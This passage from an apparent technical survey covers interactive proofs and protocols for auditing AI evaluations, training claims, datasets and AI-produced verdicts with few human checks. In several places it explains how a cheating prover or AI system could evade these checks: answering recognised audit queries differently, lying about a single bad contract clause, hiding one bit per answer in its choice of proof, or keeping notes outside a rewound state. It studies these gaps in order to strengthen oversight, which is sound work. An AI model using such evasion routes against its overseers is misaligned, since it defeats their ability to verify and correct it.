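Scores on a finer scale can make the required gap much larger. If the judges' ratings out of five can differ by one star on any answer, γ is 0.2 and the gap must be more than two stars. When both ρ and γ are above zero, the exact limit is slightly uncertain. For ρ = 3% and γ = 10%, the protocols work for gaps above 25.4 points, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can work for gaps below 24.8. Whether any protocol works for gaps between those values is an open question.

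If the gap is large enough, the auditor can accept some mismatches. Suppose the owner's judges and the auditor's judges disagree on at most 3% of cases. The auditor wants to accept a claim of 60% if it is true, but reject it if the owner's judges would find only 50% of cases useful. In the second case, the auditor's judges would find at most 53% useful, so an owner who reports 60% has to send labels that differ from theirs on at least 7% of cases. An honest owner's labels differ on at most 3%. The auditor accepts if at most 5% of the rechecked labels are mismatches, which is half the 10-point gap.

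If the owner's sample is very large, about 310 rechecks separate 3% from 7% with a 5% chance of error each way. An auditor alone would need about 1,700 judgements to find out whether its own judges would say 57% or 53%. However, the number of rechecks in Couteau and colleagues' theorem is

24g ln(12/δ)/(g − 2κ)²,

which comes to about 8,200 here for δ = 5%. That is more than the auditor would need alone, so an auditor with a gap of this size should calculate the numbers directly instead of using the formula.

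To compare scores, the auditor uses the same random threshold that turns star ratings into ones and zeros, and records a mismatch if exactly one of the two ratings reaches it. If the owner reports three stars out of five and the auditor's judge gives four, the ratings mismatch only if the threshold is 4, which has probability 1/5. The expected share of mismatches is the average difference between the scores.

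This wastes rechecks when the judges never differ by much but seldom agree exactly. Suppose their scores always lie within 0.1 of each other and the gap is 0.21. An honest owner can cause mismatches in up to 10% of rechecks, while a false claim may cause them in only 11%. Telling these rates apart takes roughly 10,000 rechecks. Couteau and colleagues therefore give a variant that counts only differences larger than a threshold γ. An honest owner's scores never differ by that much, but under a false claim at least 1.1% of the scores must. If the owner's sample is very large, about 270 rechecks are enough.

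These limits are for the worst case, in which all the disagreements favour the same side. If the owner's judges were too generous as often as they were too strict, the two averages would be equal. An auditor has no particular reason to assume that the errors balance, because the owner chooses and trains the judges.

Couteau and colleagues certify the average score that the owner's judges would give. If the claim is instead about the score that the auditor's judges would give, an auditor with enough judgements can test it alone to any precision. The auditor can also use the owner's labels and correct the reported rate by the average difference found in rechecks, which is a standard method in survey sampling. Suppose the owner reports that 60% of labels are "useful", and in 1,400 rechecks the auditor's judges change 21 labels from "useful" to "not useful" and 14 the other way. The correction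 is −7/1,400, or −0.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 59.5%.

If an honest owner's labels differ from the auditor's on at most 3% of cases, a normal approximation suggests that 1,400 rechecks are enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 58%, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. The auditor accepts if the corrected rate is at least 59% and no more than 5% of the rechecked labels differ. The 1,400 rechecks are less than a quarter of the 6,500 judgements the auditor would need alone, and the two-point gap is well below six points.

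### A fixed model behind the labels

All these protocols assume that the model is fixed before anyone draws the requests and stays unchanged until the last recheck. Otherwise, the owner could train it on those requests.

The assumption matters again when the auditor runs the model for the rechecks. If the auditor can reach the model only through the owner's servers, an owner who has falsely labelled an answer "useful" can recognise the repeated request and have a better model or a human expert write a useful answer. The label then appears correct, and even 75,000 rechecks would not reveal the fraud. To prevent this, the auditor can run the committed weights itself or require a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced each rechecked answer. With 300 rechecks, the owner has to supply only 300 proofs.

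An honest owner also needs the model to be reproducible. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a second run may give a different answer and make a correct label look false. The owner and the auditor can avoid this by including the model's random numbers in each request, so that both judge the same answer.

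## Verifying claims about training results and data

The spot-check protocol can establish that a model errs on 15% of cases, but not whether 15% is a good result for a model of that kind. The best one might err on 14% or on 2%. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) ask how an owner who has trained a model can prove to an auditor with far less data than training requires that the model is close to the best.

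One of their examples is a client who pays a company to collect data and train a model. A cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program would not show that the model is good, because the company may have used poor data, and even correct training on good data can produce a poor model.

### Nearly the best in its class

Let D be a distribution of labelled examples and H a class of models, such as all linear classifiers. L(h) is the share of examples from D that model h labels wrongly. In *PAC verification* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the auditor wants a model h that satisfies

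L(h) ≤ min L(h′) + ε,

where the minimum is over all models h′ in H. If the owner is honest, the auditor obtains such a model with probability at least 1 − δ. Whatever a dishonest owner does, the auditor accepts a model that breaks the inequality with probability at most δ.

The auditor can estimate L(h) from a few hundred labelled examples without the owner's help. The minimum of L over the class is harder to verify, because the owner has to show that no model in the class does much better than h.

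For simple classes of models, the owner can show that a model is close to the best in its class by pointing to examples that every model in the class must get partly wrong. Suppose a lender's model may only use a cut-off on credit scores. The owner reports that 12% of applicants score below 600 and would repay, and that another 12% score 650 or more and would default. A cut-off of 600 or more wrongly rejects everyone in the first group, and a lower one wrongly approves everyone in the second. Every cut-off gets at least 12% of applicants wrong, so a model that gets 15% wrong is within three percentage points of the best. The auditor only has to check these three percentages on a random sample.

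Anyone can learn a single cut-off from a few examples, so the proof saves the auditor few examples. If the lender has d branches, each with its own cut-off, learning them all takes on the order of d examples. The owner can instead send a pair of groups for each branch, and the auditor can check all the claimed percentages at once, using on the order of √d examples. In this protocol, Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee only that the model's error is at most twice the minimum, plus ε.

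### Questions with known answers

An owner may also have a better kind of data than the auditor. Suppose the owner can find the correct label of any input it chooses, for example by running an experiment, while the auditor has only random labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol for this case when the correct labels follow a weighted sum of a few parities and the inputs are uniformly random:

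1. The auditor runs an algorithm that finds the important parities by asking for the labels of chosen inputs. It arranges the questions so that a random subset of them are examples whose labels it already has.
2. The owner returns a label for every input.
3. The auditor rejects if any returned label differs from one it already knew.
4. Otherwise, the auditor uses the returned labels to find the parities, and then estimates their weights from its own random examples.

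The algorithm queries groups of related inputs, but each input on its own is uniformly random, like the auditor's examples. The owner therefore can't tell which labels the auditor knows. If the auditor knows 59 of the labels and the owner falsifies 5% of all labels, the auditor will notice with about 95% probability. An owner who falsifies far fewer may escape notice, but the algorithm relies on averages, which a few false labels hardly change.

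The auditor cannot find the label of an input it chooses, so it could not recheck labels afterwards, as it would in the spot-check protocol. It also could not easily manage without the owner's help, because such functions seem hard to learn from random examples alone.

### How much data help can save

Learning the best model in a class takes on the order of d/ε² examples, where d is now the class's VC dimension. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2026) prove that an auditor helped by a prover still needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples for every class, even if the prover knows the whole distribution.

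The proof takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which exist by the definition of the VC dimension, and compares two situations. In the first, every label is a fair coin toss, so all models err half the time. In the second, each input has a preferred label that appears with probability slightly above one half, so the best model errs slightly less than half the time.

In the first situation, an honest prover works only from coin tosses, which the auditor can also make, so the auditor can play both parts of the protocol alone. In that situation, doing so produces a model that errs half the time. In the second, the auditor's imitation of the prover is one possible cheating prover, so soundness requires the auditor either to reject or to obtain a model that is better than chance. The auditor can then tell which situation it is in with a short test of the model.

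However, telling the situations apart takes about √d/ε² examples, because the auditor learns about the preferences only from inputs it draws more than once. If the preferred label has probability 1/2 + 2ε, two labels for the same input agree with probability 1/2 + 8ε², and the auditor needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ such pairs to detect the excess over 1/2. A sample of m examples contains about m²/(2d) pairs that share an input, so m must be on the order of √d/ε².

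For a neural network with ten billion weights, d is typically at least ten billion, so √d/ε² is at least 40 million when ε is five percentage points, ignoring constant factors. A buyer of a large model would do better to compare it with a few named rivals on the same few thousand tests, although this can't show how the model compares with ones nobody has built.

Some classes do allow the full saving. One is the class of models that output yes when a number between 0 and 1 lies in any of d intervals. In Mutreja and Shafer's protocol, the owner cuts the range into d/ε stretches that each contain a share ε/d of the examples, and reports a table of how common each label is in each stretch. The auditor tests the table against its own sample, then uses it to find a good set of intervals. Treating each stretch as a single point adds little error, because d intervals have only 2d endpoints, and the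 stretches that contain them hold at most 2ε of the examples.

The auditor's sample size grows as √d and the honest owner's as d². With d = 10,000 intervals, and ignoring all other factors, the auditor needs 100 examples and the owner needs 100 million, while someone who simply learns the model needs 10,000. The protocol therefore suits an owner who can very easily obtain large amounts of data.

In other cases, a prover's help barely reduces the number of examples the auditor needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every model outputs "no" on exactly half of about d² inputs. If the correct answer is always "yes", the best model is the one whose "no" inputs come up least often. Finding it takes on the order of d examples with or without a prover, because the auditor has to learn which inputs are common. This bound applies only if the auditor must choose a model from the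 class, since a model outside it could output "yes" every time and never be wrong.

In *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*, Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2026) find many problems in which a party with little memory or weak access to data gains nothing from an untrusted prover. For example, in most problems where quantum memory matters, a quantum device with little of it cannot compensate by exchanging ordinary messages with a better-equipped prover, though exchanging quantum messages can help.

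Few practical training methods provably find the best model in a class, so Mutreja and Shafer also define a weaker guarantee, that a model is at most ε worse than what a named algorithm would produce on average. They give a protocol for algorithms that use the data only by asking questions whose answers are estimated averages, provided that the questions divide the data into few groups. For example, twenty age limits divide people into 21 groups, but twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions can divide them into about a million.

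Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that developers might one day prove that an AI design matches what people want before they switch it on, without having to define formally what people want. PAC verification would be a weak basis for such a proof. It bounds a design's average error relative to the best design in the class, so a design could pass and still fail disastrously on rare inputs, or on common ones if every other design in the class failed on them too.

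### Claims about a source of data

An owner may also make a claim about data, for example that a stream contains at least 500 million distinct documents. Formally, this is a claim about an unknown distribution over N possible items, from which the auditor can draw random samples.

The simplest proof is a table of the probability of every item. The auditor checks that the table has the claimed property, then tests the table against a sample the auditor has drawn. If the table gives a billion items equal probability, 316,000 draws should contain about 50 pairs of identical items. If only half of the items occur, there will be about 100 pairs. For N items, this test needs on the order of √N draws, because with many fewer the auditor would see no pairs.

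Sending a billion probabilities is impractical, and later protocols avoid it. For many properties that do not depend on the items' names, such as the number of distinct items, there are protocols that are sound against any prover and require the auditor to draw about √N samples. Herman and Rothblum's 2024 argument system extends this to nearly every property that a computer can efficiently decide from the table, but it assumes secure hash functions. Their *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* does not need that assumption. It covers properties that shallow circuits can decide, and the auditor draws more than √N samples but fewer than N.

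These proofs can greatly reduce the number of samples an auditor needs. Working alone, an auditor needs on the order of N/log N samples to estimate the number of different items, or about 50 million for a billion items, ignoring constant factors. With the owner's help, the auditor needs about 32,000. The honest owner needs on the order of a billion, only about 20 times what the auditor would need alone.

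Herman and Rothblum recount Chiesa and Gur's proof that an auditor with a prover's help still needs on the order of √N samples to check the claim that all N items are equally likely, as many as without help. The claim specifies the distribution completely, so the auditor can generate the honest prover's messages itself.

### When the owner must draw N samples

If the claim is only that the data are spread evenly over some unknown subset of the N items, it is harder to test. An example from Herman and Rothblum shows why. In one source, 500 million of a billion items each have probability two in a billion. In another, 500 million items each have probability one in a billion, and 167 million each have probability three in a billion. Samples from the two contain the same number of identical pairs on average, so the auditor has to count triples. Ten million draws contain about 667 triples from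 the first source and about 833 from the second. Triples only start to appear after about N^(2/3) draws, which is a million here.

With the owner's help, about √N draws are enough for the auditor if the honest owner draws on the order of N. Herman and Rothblum proved that if the honest owner draws far fewer, the auditor still needs at least about N^(2/3).

The proof shows that an auditor could forge the messages of an owner with fewer samples. It assumes that the owner sends all its samples and nothing else, which loses no generality because the auditor can compute any other message from them. The auditor wants to know whether an unknown source is uniform over half of N items, and proceeds as follows:

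1. It adds N new items and picks half of them as a known set. It builds a mixed source that draws from the unknown source half the time and uniformly from the known set otherwise. If the unknown source is uniform over N/2 items, the mixed source is uniform over N.
2. It simulates an honest owner's sample from a uniform source over N items and records only how many items appear once, twice and so on.
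3. It fills in this pattern with items from the known set. This takes no draws from the unknown source.
4. It draws the verifier's sample from the mixed source, renames all 2N items at random in both samples, and runs the verifier on the result.

If the claim is true, all items in the mixed source are equally likely. After the random renaming, the verifier cannot tell that the forged sample came only from the known set, so it accepts as it would with an honest owner. If the claim is far from true, the verifier rejects the forged sample as it would any cheating prover's message. The auditor has therefore tested the source without the owner's help, using only as many draws as the verifier makes, so that number must be at least about N^(2/3). The forgery fails only if the honest owner's sample contains more than N/2 different items, the number in the known set.

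A buyer of data may be unable to draw even √N samples before paying. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) raises this problem and examines what a verifier can check with a constant number of samples. Its main example is proving that two distributions are far apart. The coin-toss game for graphs suggests a method. The buyer secretly picks one of two data sources, draws an item and asks the seller which source it came from. If the sources are identical, the seller is right half the time. If their total variation distance is 50%, a seller who knows both well is right 75% of the time. The buyer can distinguish these cases in about 40 rounds, however large N is. A seller could use this method to prove that its data differ from the buyer's existing data, but not that two sources are the same.

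### Noisy data

In the results above, the owner and the auditor see the same data. In September 2026, Amit, Rothblum and Goldwasser studied proofs in which each side sees its own noisy copy, with errors that stay the same when the data is reread. According to Couteau and colleagues, the three show that interactive proofs of proximity exist for every property in NC if the honest prover's copy has no errors and the noise rate is known. If either condition fails, some properties in a smaller class, NC¹, have no such proof, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

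The number of records an auditor must spot-check depends on how often the auditor's own labels are wrong. Suppose 2% of the auditor's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random. An honest owner with perfect labels will disagree with the auditor on 2% of records, and an owner who falsifies 2% of the labels will disagree on about 3.9%. Telling the two apart with a 5% chance of error each way takes about 820 checks. If the auditor's labels were perfect, it would take 149. If the auditor's error rate could be anything from 2% to 4%, no number of checks could distinguish this falsification from the auditor's own errors.

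### Statements about a private training set

All the proofs about distributions require the auditor to draw its own samples. An auditor can sample a public source, such as the web, directly, but can access a private training set only through its owner, who could supply samples from a cleaner dataset instead.

A commitment helps, and it also turns the data set into a fixed list, so the lower bound for distributions does not apply. Suppose an owner claims that a billion records contain no duplicates. The owner can sort the records, commit to the sorted list with a hash tree, and open any entry the auditor requests. The auditor picks random entries and looks up each one by binary search, rejecting if any two entries along the way are equal or out of order. Entries that pass must all be different, so if 5% of the list is extra copies, each lookup fails with probability at least 5%. With 59 lookups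 of about 30 entries each, the auditor opens fewer than 1,800 entries and has a 95% chance of detecting the copies.

The claim that a training set contains no medical records is much harder to establish. Even if 3,000 randomly opened entries include none, the list could still contain almost a million. The commitment also doesn't show that the owner trained the model on this list and nothing else. For that, the auditor needs a proof that the training computation started from the committed data and produced the committed weights.

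## Checking a long computation with few human judgements

A proof that training on a certain dataset produced certain weights is useful only if checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the training run. Many such proofs build on the *sum-check protocol*, which lets a verifier check the total of a very long list without adding it up.

### The sum-check protocol

Suppose the list is 2, 5, 7, 14, and the prover claims that the total is 28. Both sides calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. They represent the list by the polynomial

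g(x, y) = 2 + 3x + 5y + 4xy,

whose values at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are the four numbers. An honest prover convinces the verifier as follows:

1. The prover sends the polynomial p(x) = g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is 9 + 10x. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 9 + 19 = 28.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and works out p(40) = 409, which is 5 modulo 101. The prover now has to show that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) = 5.
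3. The prover sends q(y) = g(40, y), which is 21 + 64y modulo 101. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 21 + 85 = 106, which is 5 modulo 101.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and works out q(7) = 65. It then computes g(40, 7) directly, also gets 65, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the total is 30. The true p would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a different straight line, such as 9 + 12x, which gives 9 + 21 = 30. Katz's *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications* begins with the theorem that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. It follows that two different straight lines agree at one point at most. These two agree only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the remaining claim is true and the prover can answer honestly from then on. If the verifier picks 40, the prover is committed to claiming that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) is 85,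 although it is 5. The prover then has to send another false line, such as 21 + 43y. At 7 this line gives 19, but g(40, 7) is 65, so the verifier rejects.

The prover has at most one chance in 101 of escaping detection in each of the two rounds, so a false total passes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. In general, with v variables and degree at most d in each, the bound is vd divided by the modulus, which must be prime. A list of a billion numbers needs 30 variables, and with a prime modulus near 2^61, a false total passes with probability below 10^−16. The verifier makes 30 easy checks and, as ZKProof (2020) explains, computes g at a single random point instead of at a billion points. Computing g there is quick if g has a short formula, but if the numbers follow no pattern, the verifier has to read the whole list.

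### From sums to whole computations

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for delegated computation applies sum-check repeatedly. It treats a computation as a stack of layers, in which each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. Each layer has its own polynomial, which agrees with the gates' values at points whose coordinates are all zeros and ones, as g does with the list. The value of a layer's polynomial at any point is a sum over pairs of gates in the layer below, so sum-check can turn a claim about one layer's polynomial into a claim about the next layer's polynomial at a random point. The verifier starts from the claimed output and works down to the input, whose polynomial it can evaluate itself because it has the input. The prover never has to send the values of the layers in between.

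The verifier's work grows with the length of the input plus the number of layers, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as the gates are wired in a regular pattern. Checking a billion gates in 1,000 layers therefore takes much less work than running the computation. But if each of a billion steps depends on the one before, the computation has a billion layers, and checking it saves the verifier no work.

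Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol doesn't have this limitation. The prover writes a long proof in a special format in which any false proof has errors in many places. The prover then commits to the proof with a hash tree and reveals only the few places that the verifier picks at random. The messages stay short however long the computation is. Silvio Micali later removed the interaction by deriving the verifier's choices from a hash of the commitment. Both protocols are arguments, which means they are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

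Kilian's protocol also covers claims about data the verifier never sees. For instance, a prover can show that it knows a list that matches a given commitment and makes a given program output "yes".

### Rounded arithmetic

The calculations so far are exact, but neural networks mostly use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* (2019) illustrates the problem with 1.11 × 2.22. Earlier protocols could verify that the product is 2.4642, but not that it rounds to 2.46. Without rounding, the numbers get longer with every multiplication. The verifier also can't ignore small errors, because modular arithmetic has no useful notion of "nearly equal". A prover whose total is off by one is almost as likely to fail the last check as one whose total is off by fifty.

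*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025; published 2026) presents a version of sum-check in which each check passes if the two sides differ by at most δ. The protocol works most naturally with complex numbers, and its analysis relies on how polynomials behave on the unit circle. If the prover's total is off by Δ, its chance of escaping detection depends on δ/Δ. With polynomials of degree one and random points on the unit circle, the prover can shrink the error below δ in one round with probability roughly δ/Δ. An error 100 times the tolerance therefore escapes in about 1% of rounds, while an error close to the tolerance looks like ordinary rounding.

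Checking each layer of a network to within a small tolerance does not guarantee that the final output is approximately correct. In *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference*, Zamir (2026) proves that for any network there is another that computes the same function but lets a cheating prover steer the final output anywhere within a set range, using errors in each layer no larger than those of rounding. Small errors can grow as they pass through a network. For example, an error of one billionth that doubles at every layer exceeds 1,000 after 40 layers. An auditor who relies on tolerances therefore has to know how the network amplifies errors, and the owner designs the network.

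### Questions without a formula

Even with rounding solved, the verifier needs the whole computation in mathematical form. But many tasks for AI systems depend on something outside the computation, such as a lawyer's opinion of a clause or the contents of a web page. Complexity theorists model such a source as an *oracle*. The protocol can use an oracle's answers to questions but not its inner workings.

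Suppose the four numbers in the sum-check example were a lawyer's ratings of four clauses. At the end of the protocol, the verifier needs the value of g(40, 7), but no clause corresponds to that point. The verifier could compute g(40, 7) from the ratings, but would need all four, so the protocol would not reduce the lawyer's work.

A protocol *relativizes* if its guarantees hold for any oracle that both sides can query. Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs does not relativize, but a similar theorem about debates between two provers does. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes researchers at the UK AI Security Institute who hold that an interactive proof must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

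No protocol with a single prover can relativize for all computations and still save many oracle queries. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this for an oracle that answers at random. Suppose a computation asks 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even, so that changing any one answer changes the result. A cheating prover can pick one question at random, pretend that its answer is the opposite, and otherwise follow the protocol. Its messages are exactly what an honest prover would send if that answer really were the opposite, so the verifier can detect the cheating only by asking the oracle that question.

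If the verifier asks q questions, the chance of this is at most q/10,000. As with hidden triggers, completeness and soundness require that chance to be at least 1/3, so q must be at least 3,334. The cheating prover does no more work than an honest one, so it doesn't help to assume that provers have limited computing power or to add rounds of questioning.

### Computations that survive some wrong answers

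The impossibility depends on a computation whose output can change if one of the oracle's answers is wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only *robust* computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. They consider this restriction natural when the oracle is a person, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right means little.

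Suppose an AI system has read a company's correspondence and reports that the company took part in fixing prices. The agreed procedure for reaching a verdict asks a lawyer 10,000 short questions, such as whether a certain email refers to a competitor's prices, and its later questions depend on earlier answers. A program combines the answers into a verdict, which would be the same even if 100 of them were wrong. ε is therefore 1%. The simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols then works like this:

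1. The AI system carries out the procedure, records all 10,000 questions and answers, and commits to the record with a hash tree.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a record that matches the commitment, contains the questions the procedure would ask given those answers, and leads to the reported verdict.
3. The verifier picks entries at random and the system opens them.
4. The verifier puts those questions to the lawyer and rejects if any answer differs from the record.

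If the verdict is false, step 2 guarantees that the record contains at least 101 wrong answers. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, here 200, and the chance that these miss every wrong answer is at most 13.5%. With 299 checks, that chance falls below 5%. At two minutes per question, the lawyer would need 333 hours to answer every question but only ten to make 299 checks. The number of checks depends on ε, not on the length of the procedure, so 299 would also be enough for a million questions.

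Step 2 prevents a system from recording truthful answers and then reporting a verdict that doesn't follow from them. It also prevents the system from replacing the procedure's questions with easier ones.

In the mathematical model, the honest prover can consult the oracle as often as it likes. In practice, the AI system has to predict the lawyer's answers, because otherwise somebody would still have to pay for 333 hours of the lawyer's time. If it predicts 99.9% of them correctly, ten answers are wrong and the verdict is still right, but there is a 26% chance that the 299 checks find a wrong answer and the verifier rejects the verdict. A verifier who wants to accept up to 0.2% wrong answers, and to limit the chances of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting to 5% each, could make about 920 checks and allow four mismatches.

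### Doing without a commitment

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power, which could open a hash tree in more than one way. These protocols use an interactive proof of proximity to show that the record is close to one that leads to the claimed result. Only the prover has the record, so the verifier must ask the prover for each entry it needs and then check it. Checking an answer takes one question to the oracle. If all the questions follow from the input alone, the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum can show that the prover has given the right questions.

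When questions depend on earlier answers, the procedure has several levels. The verifier needs a separate proof of proximity for each level, working from the last to the first. Each proof shows only that the prover's record is close to some record that fits. Several records might be close enough, so a cheating prover could use one in one proof and another in the next. To prevent this, the prover has to send a *checksum* of every level at the start, designed so that at most one nearby record can match it.

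For example, suppose a list of numbers may contain one wrong entry. The checksum can be two numbers, the sum of the entries and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position. Two candidate lists, each with one wrong entry, differ in at most two positions, i and j. If their sums are equal, the differences at these positions are u and −u for some number u. If their weighted sums are also equal, (i − j)u is zero, so u is zero and the lists are the same. To allow for 100 wrong entries, the checksum needs 200 such numbers.

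The table gives the number of oracle queries and rounds in Chen and colleagues' four protocols, omitting constant factors and most logarithmic ones. D is the number of layers in the computation, d is the number of levels of questions, and the first two protocols have an error of at most 2^−σ.

| Kind of computation | Sound against | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions known from the input | Any prover | σ/ε | D |
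| Robust, questions depend on earlier answers | Any prover | σd/ε | dD |
| Robust, either kind of question | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | Constant |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | Logarithmic |

Requiring soundness against any prover can eliminate most of the saving. If the price-fixing procedure had ten levels and the verifier wanted an error of 5%, σd/ε would be about 4,300, and the omitted factors could raise it above 10,000.

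*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the checksums and the cryptography by assuming that the verifier controls the machine that runs the AI system. The verifier saves a snapshot of the system after it has settled on a record and restores that snapshot before every question, so no reply can depend on the verifier's other questions. The protocol needs about 1/ε oracle queries even when questions depend on earlier answers. It fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

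Guan and colleagues say they avoid cryptography partly because AI is bringing its unproven assumptions under closer scrutiny. They cite two papers from October 2026 that claim to refute the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logical puzzles are, based on AI discoveries. If that claim holds, a third paper gives a subexponential algorithm for the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on. None of the three papers presents an attack on hash functions.

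Guan and colleagues also tested their protocol with a small network as the oracle, which guessed a handwritten digit from six pixels. The computation reported whether most of these glimpses of an image suggested a certain digit. With 67 million glimpses, the verifier typically needed 80 oracle queries for an error below one in a trillion. The prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation. The verifier needed so few queries because Guan and colleagues had chosen images with clear majorities, and the results would have been the same even if about 30% of the answers were wrong. They point out that for a simple majority the verifier could have sampled about as many glimpses without a prover. A prover is useful when the computation does more than count the answers, or uses them to choose later questions, as the price-fixing procedure does.

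### Proofs that other people can check

In all these protocols, the verifier must keep its choice of checks secret until the prover has fixed its answers. This is awkward if many customers want to rely on one proof. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) constructs non-interactive proofs for robust computations. The prover can extend a proof as the task goes on without redoing the earlier part. The verifier needs a secret key to check the proof, and this key hides the choice of checks. Goldwasser and Kalai also prove that there is no general way to avoid the secret if the public data are short, the verifier asks few questions and its checks involve no randomness.

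The secret isn't needed if the oracle signs its answers digitally. Anyone can then check a short proof that every answer in the record has a valid signature, without asking the oracle anything. The computation doesn't have to be robust either. This suits a database that signs answers automatically, but it saves no human judgements, because the lawyer would have to answer and sign all 10,000 questions.

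### Oracles with a formula

Robustness is also unnecessary if the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial. In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the prover commits to a polynomial G that gives the i-th question at the point i, and to a polynomial F that gives the answers. The prover also proves, again with Kilian's protocol, that these questions and answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier then picks a random point u and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If any answer in the record is wrong, F differs from the polynomial of right answers, and the two can agree at only a small fraction of the possible points. With 10,000 questions, an oracle of degree 100 and about 2^128 possible points, they agree at u with probability below 10^−32.

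One query is enough, but u is almost never one of the 10,000 points that stand for real questions. The verifier is asking for the equivalent of g(40, 7), which a lawyer cannot answer because it doesn't correspond to a real question. Any database can be extended to such points, but computing a value there generally means reading the whole database, so someone the verifier trusts has to do that. Chen and colleagues regard the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

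### A contract with one bad clause

Chen and colleagues introduce their work with the example of an AI system that writes a long legal contract in which every passage must be right. Their protocols for robust computations don't fit this case well. Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses and one of them gives away the client's patents. The procedure is to ask a lawyer about each clause and approve the contract if all the answers are favourable. A system could change the verdict by lying about the one bad clause, which accounts for only 0.1% of the answers. The lawyer would have to check 950 clauses for a 95% chance of finding it, and checking 299 would give only a 30% chance.

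They suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. In this case it makes matters worse. If five lawyers judge every clause, a cheating system has to falsify three answers instead of one, but it can hide them among 5,000. The verifier now needs about 3,160 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, more than three times as many as one lawyer would need to check the whole contract. Asking more people increases the number of false answers required and the total number of answers in about the same proportion, so the share of false answers stays small.

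If the system claims only that at most a few clauses are bad, a random sample can test that claim, as it can test a harm rate. But this assurance isn't enough for the client, who can lose the patents because of one bad clause in 1,000. Nor is it enough for the price-fixing verdict if a single email can settle it, or for a security review of a program with one exploitable flaw.

Robustness can also vary from one input to the next. A majority vote over 10,000 answers survives any 100 errors only if at least 5,101 of the answers agree. The verifier has to know how close the vote was before choosing the number of checks, but only an honest record would show that. If the verifier assumes that ε is 1% when it is 0.1%, the 299 checks miss a false result about 74% of the time.

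The verifier also needs a description of the procedure, meaning which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Nobody has such a description for writing a good contract. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any similar protocol could work for tasks that people don't know how to do.

### Models that prove their own answers

If a task has a precise definition of a correct answer, a developer can train a model to supply a proof with each answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such models *self-proving*. The model answers an input, then responds to questions from a fixed verification program that people have written and analysed. For every input, the program rejects a wrong answer with high probability, whichever model is responding. Training affects only how often the model gives a correct answer and proves it.

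Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model learns to imitate records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verification program. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model produces its own attempts and learns from those the program accepts. Annotated versions of both methods add intermediate steps of the calculation.

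They tested transcript learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. A correct answer has a short proof. For example, to prove that the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35 is 7, a model can state that 7 divides both numbers and that 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 must then also divide 7, so no common divisor can be larger than 7. Checking this proof takes a few simple calculations, and no wrong answer can pass.

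| Training of a model with 6.7 million parameters | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Learning to prove its answers made the model slightly less accurate. With plain transcripts, it also left more than a third of its correct answers unproved. The last model is still the most useful to a user, because an accepted proof verifies the specific answer they asked for, which an accuracy rate cannot do.

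Such a proof certifies that one output meets one formal specification. Amit and colleagues' definition also covers systems that write mathematical proofs for a proof checker such as Lean, which confirms that the theorem follows but checks nothing else about the system. A model could prove that every divisor it computes is correct and still give harmful advice in its next answer, or behave differently under test in any task that has no verification program.

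The specification may not determine everything about the output it covers. A program can be proved to sort a list correctly and still send the list to a stranger if the specification doesn't forbid it. The divisor proofs leave a choice too, because −3 × 91 + 8 × 35 is also 7. The verification program accepts either proof, so a model could pass on one bit of information in every answer by choosing between them.

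## Using two systems with opposed interests

A lawyer helped by one AI system must still read nearly all of a long contract to be fairly sure of finding its only bad clause. A second system that is rewarded for finding faults could point out the bad clause, and the lawyer would have to read only that one. The lawyer doesn't have to trust either system, because he or she can reject an objection to a good clause by reading the clause.

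### Halving a disagreement

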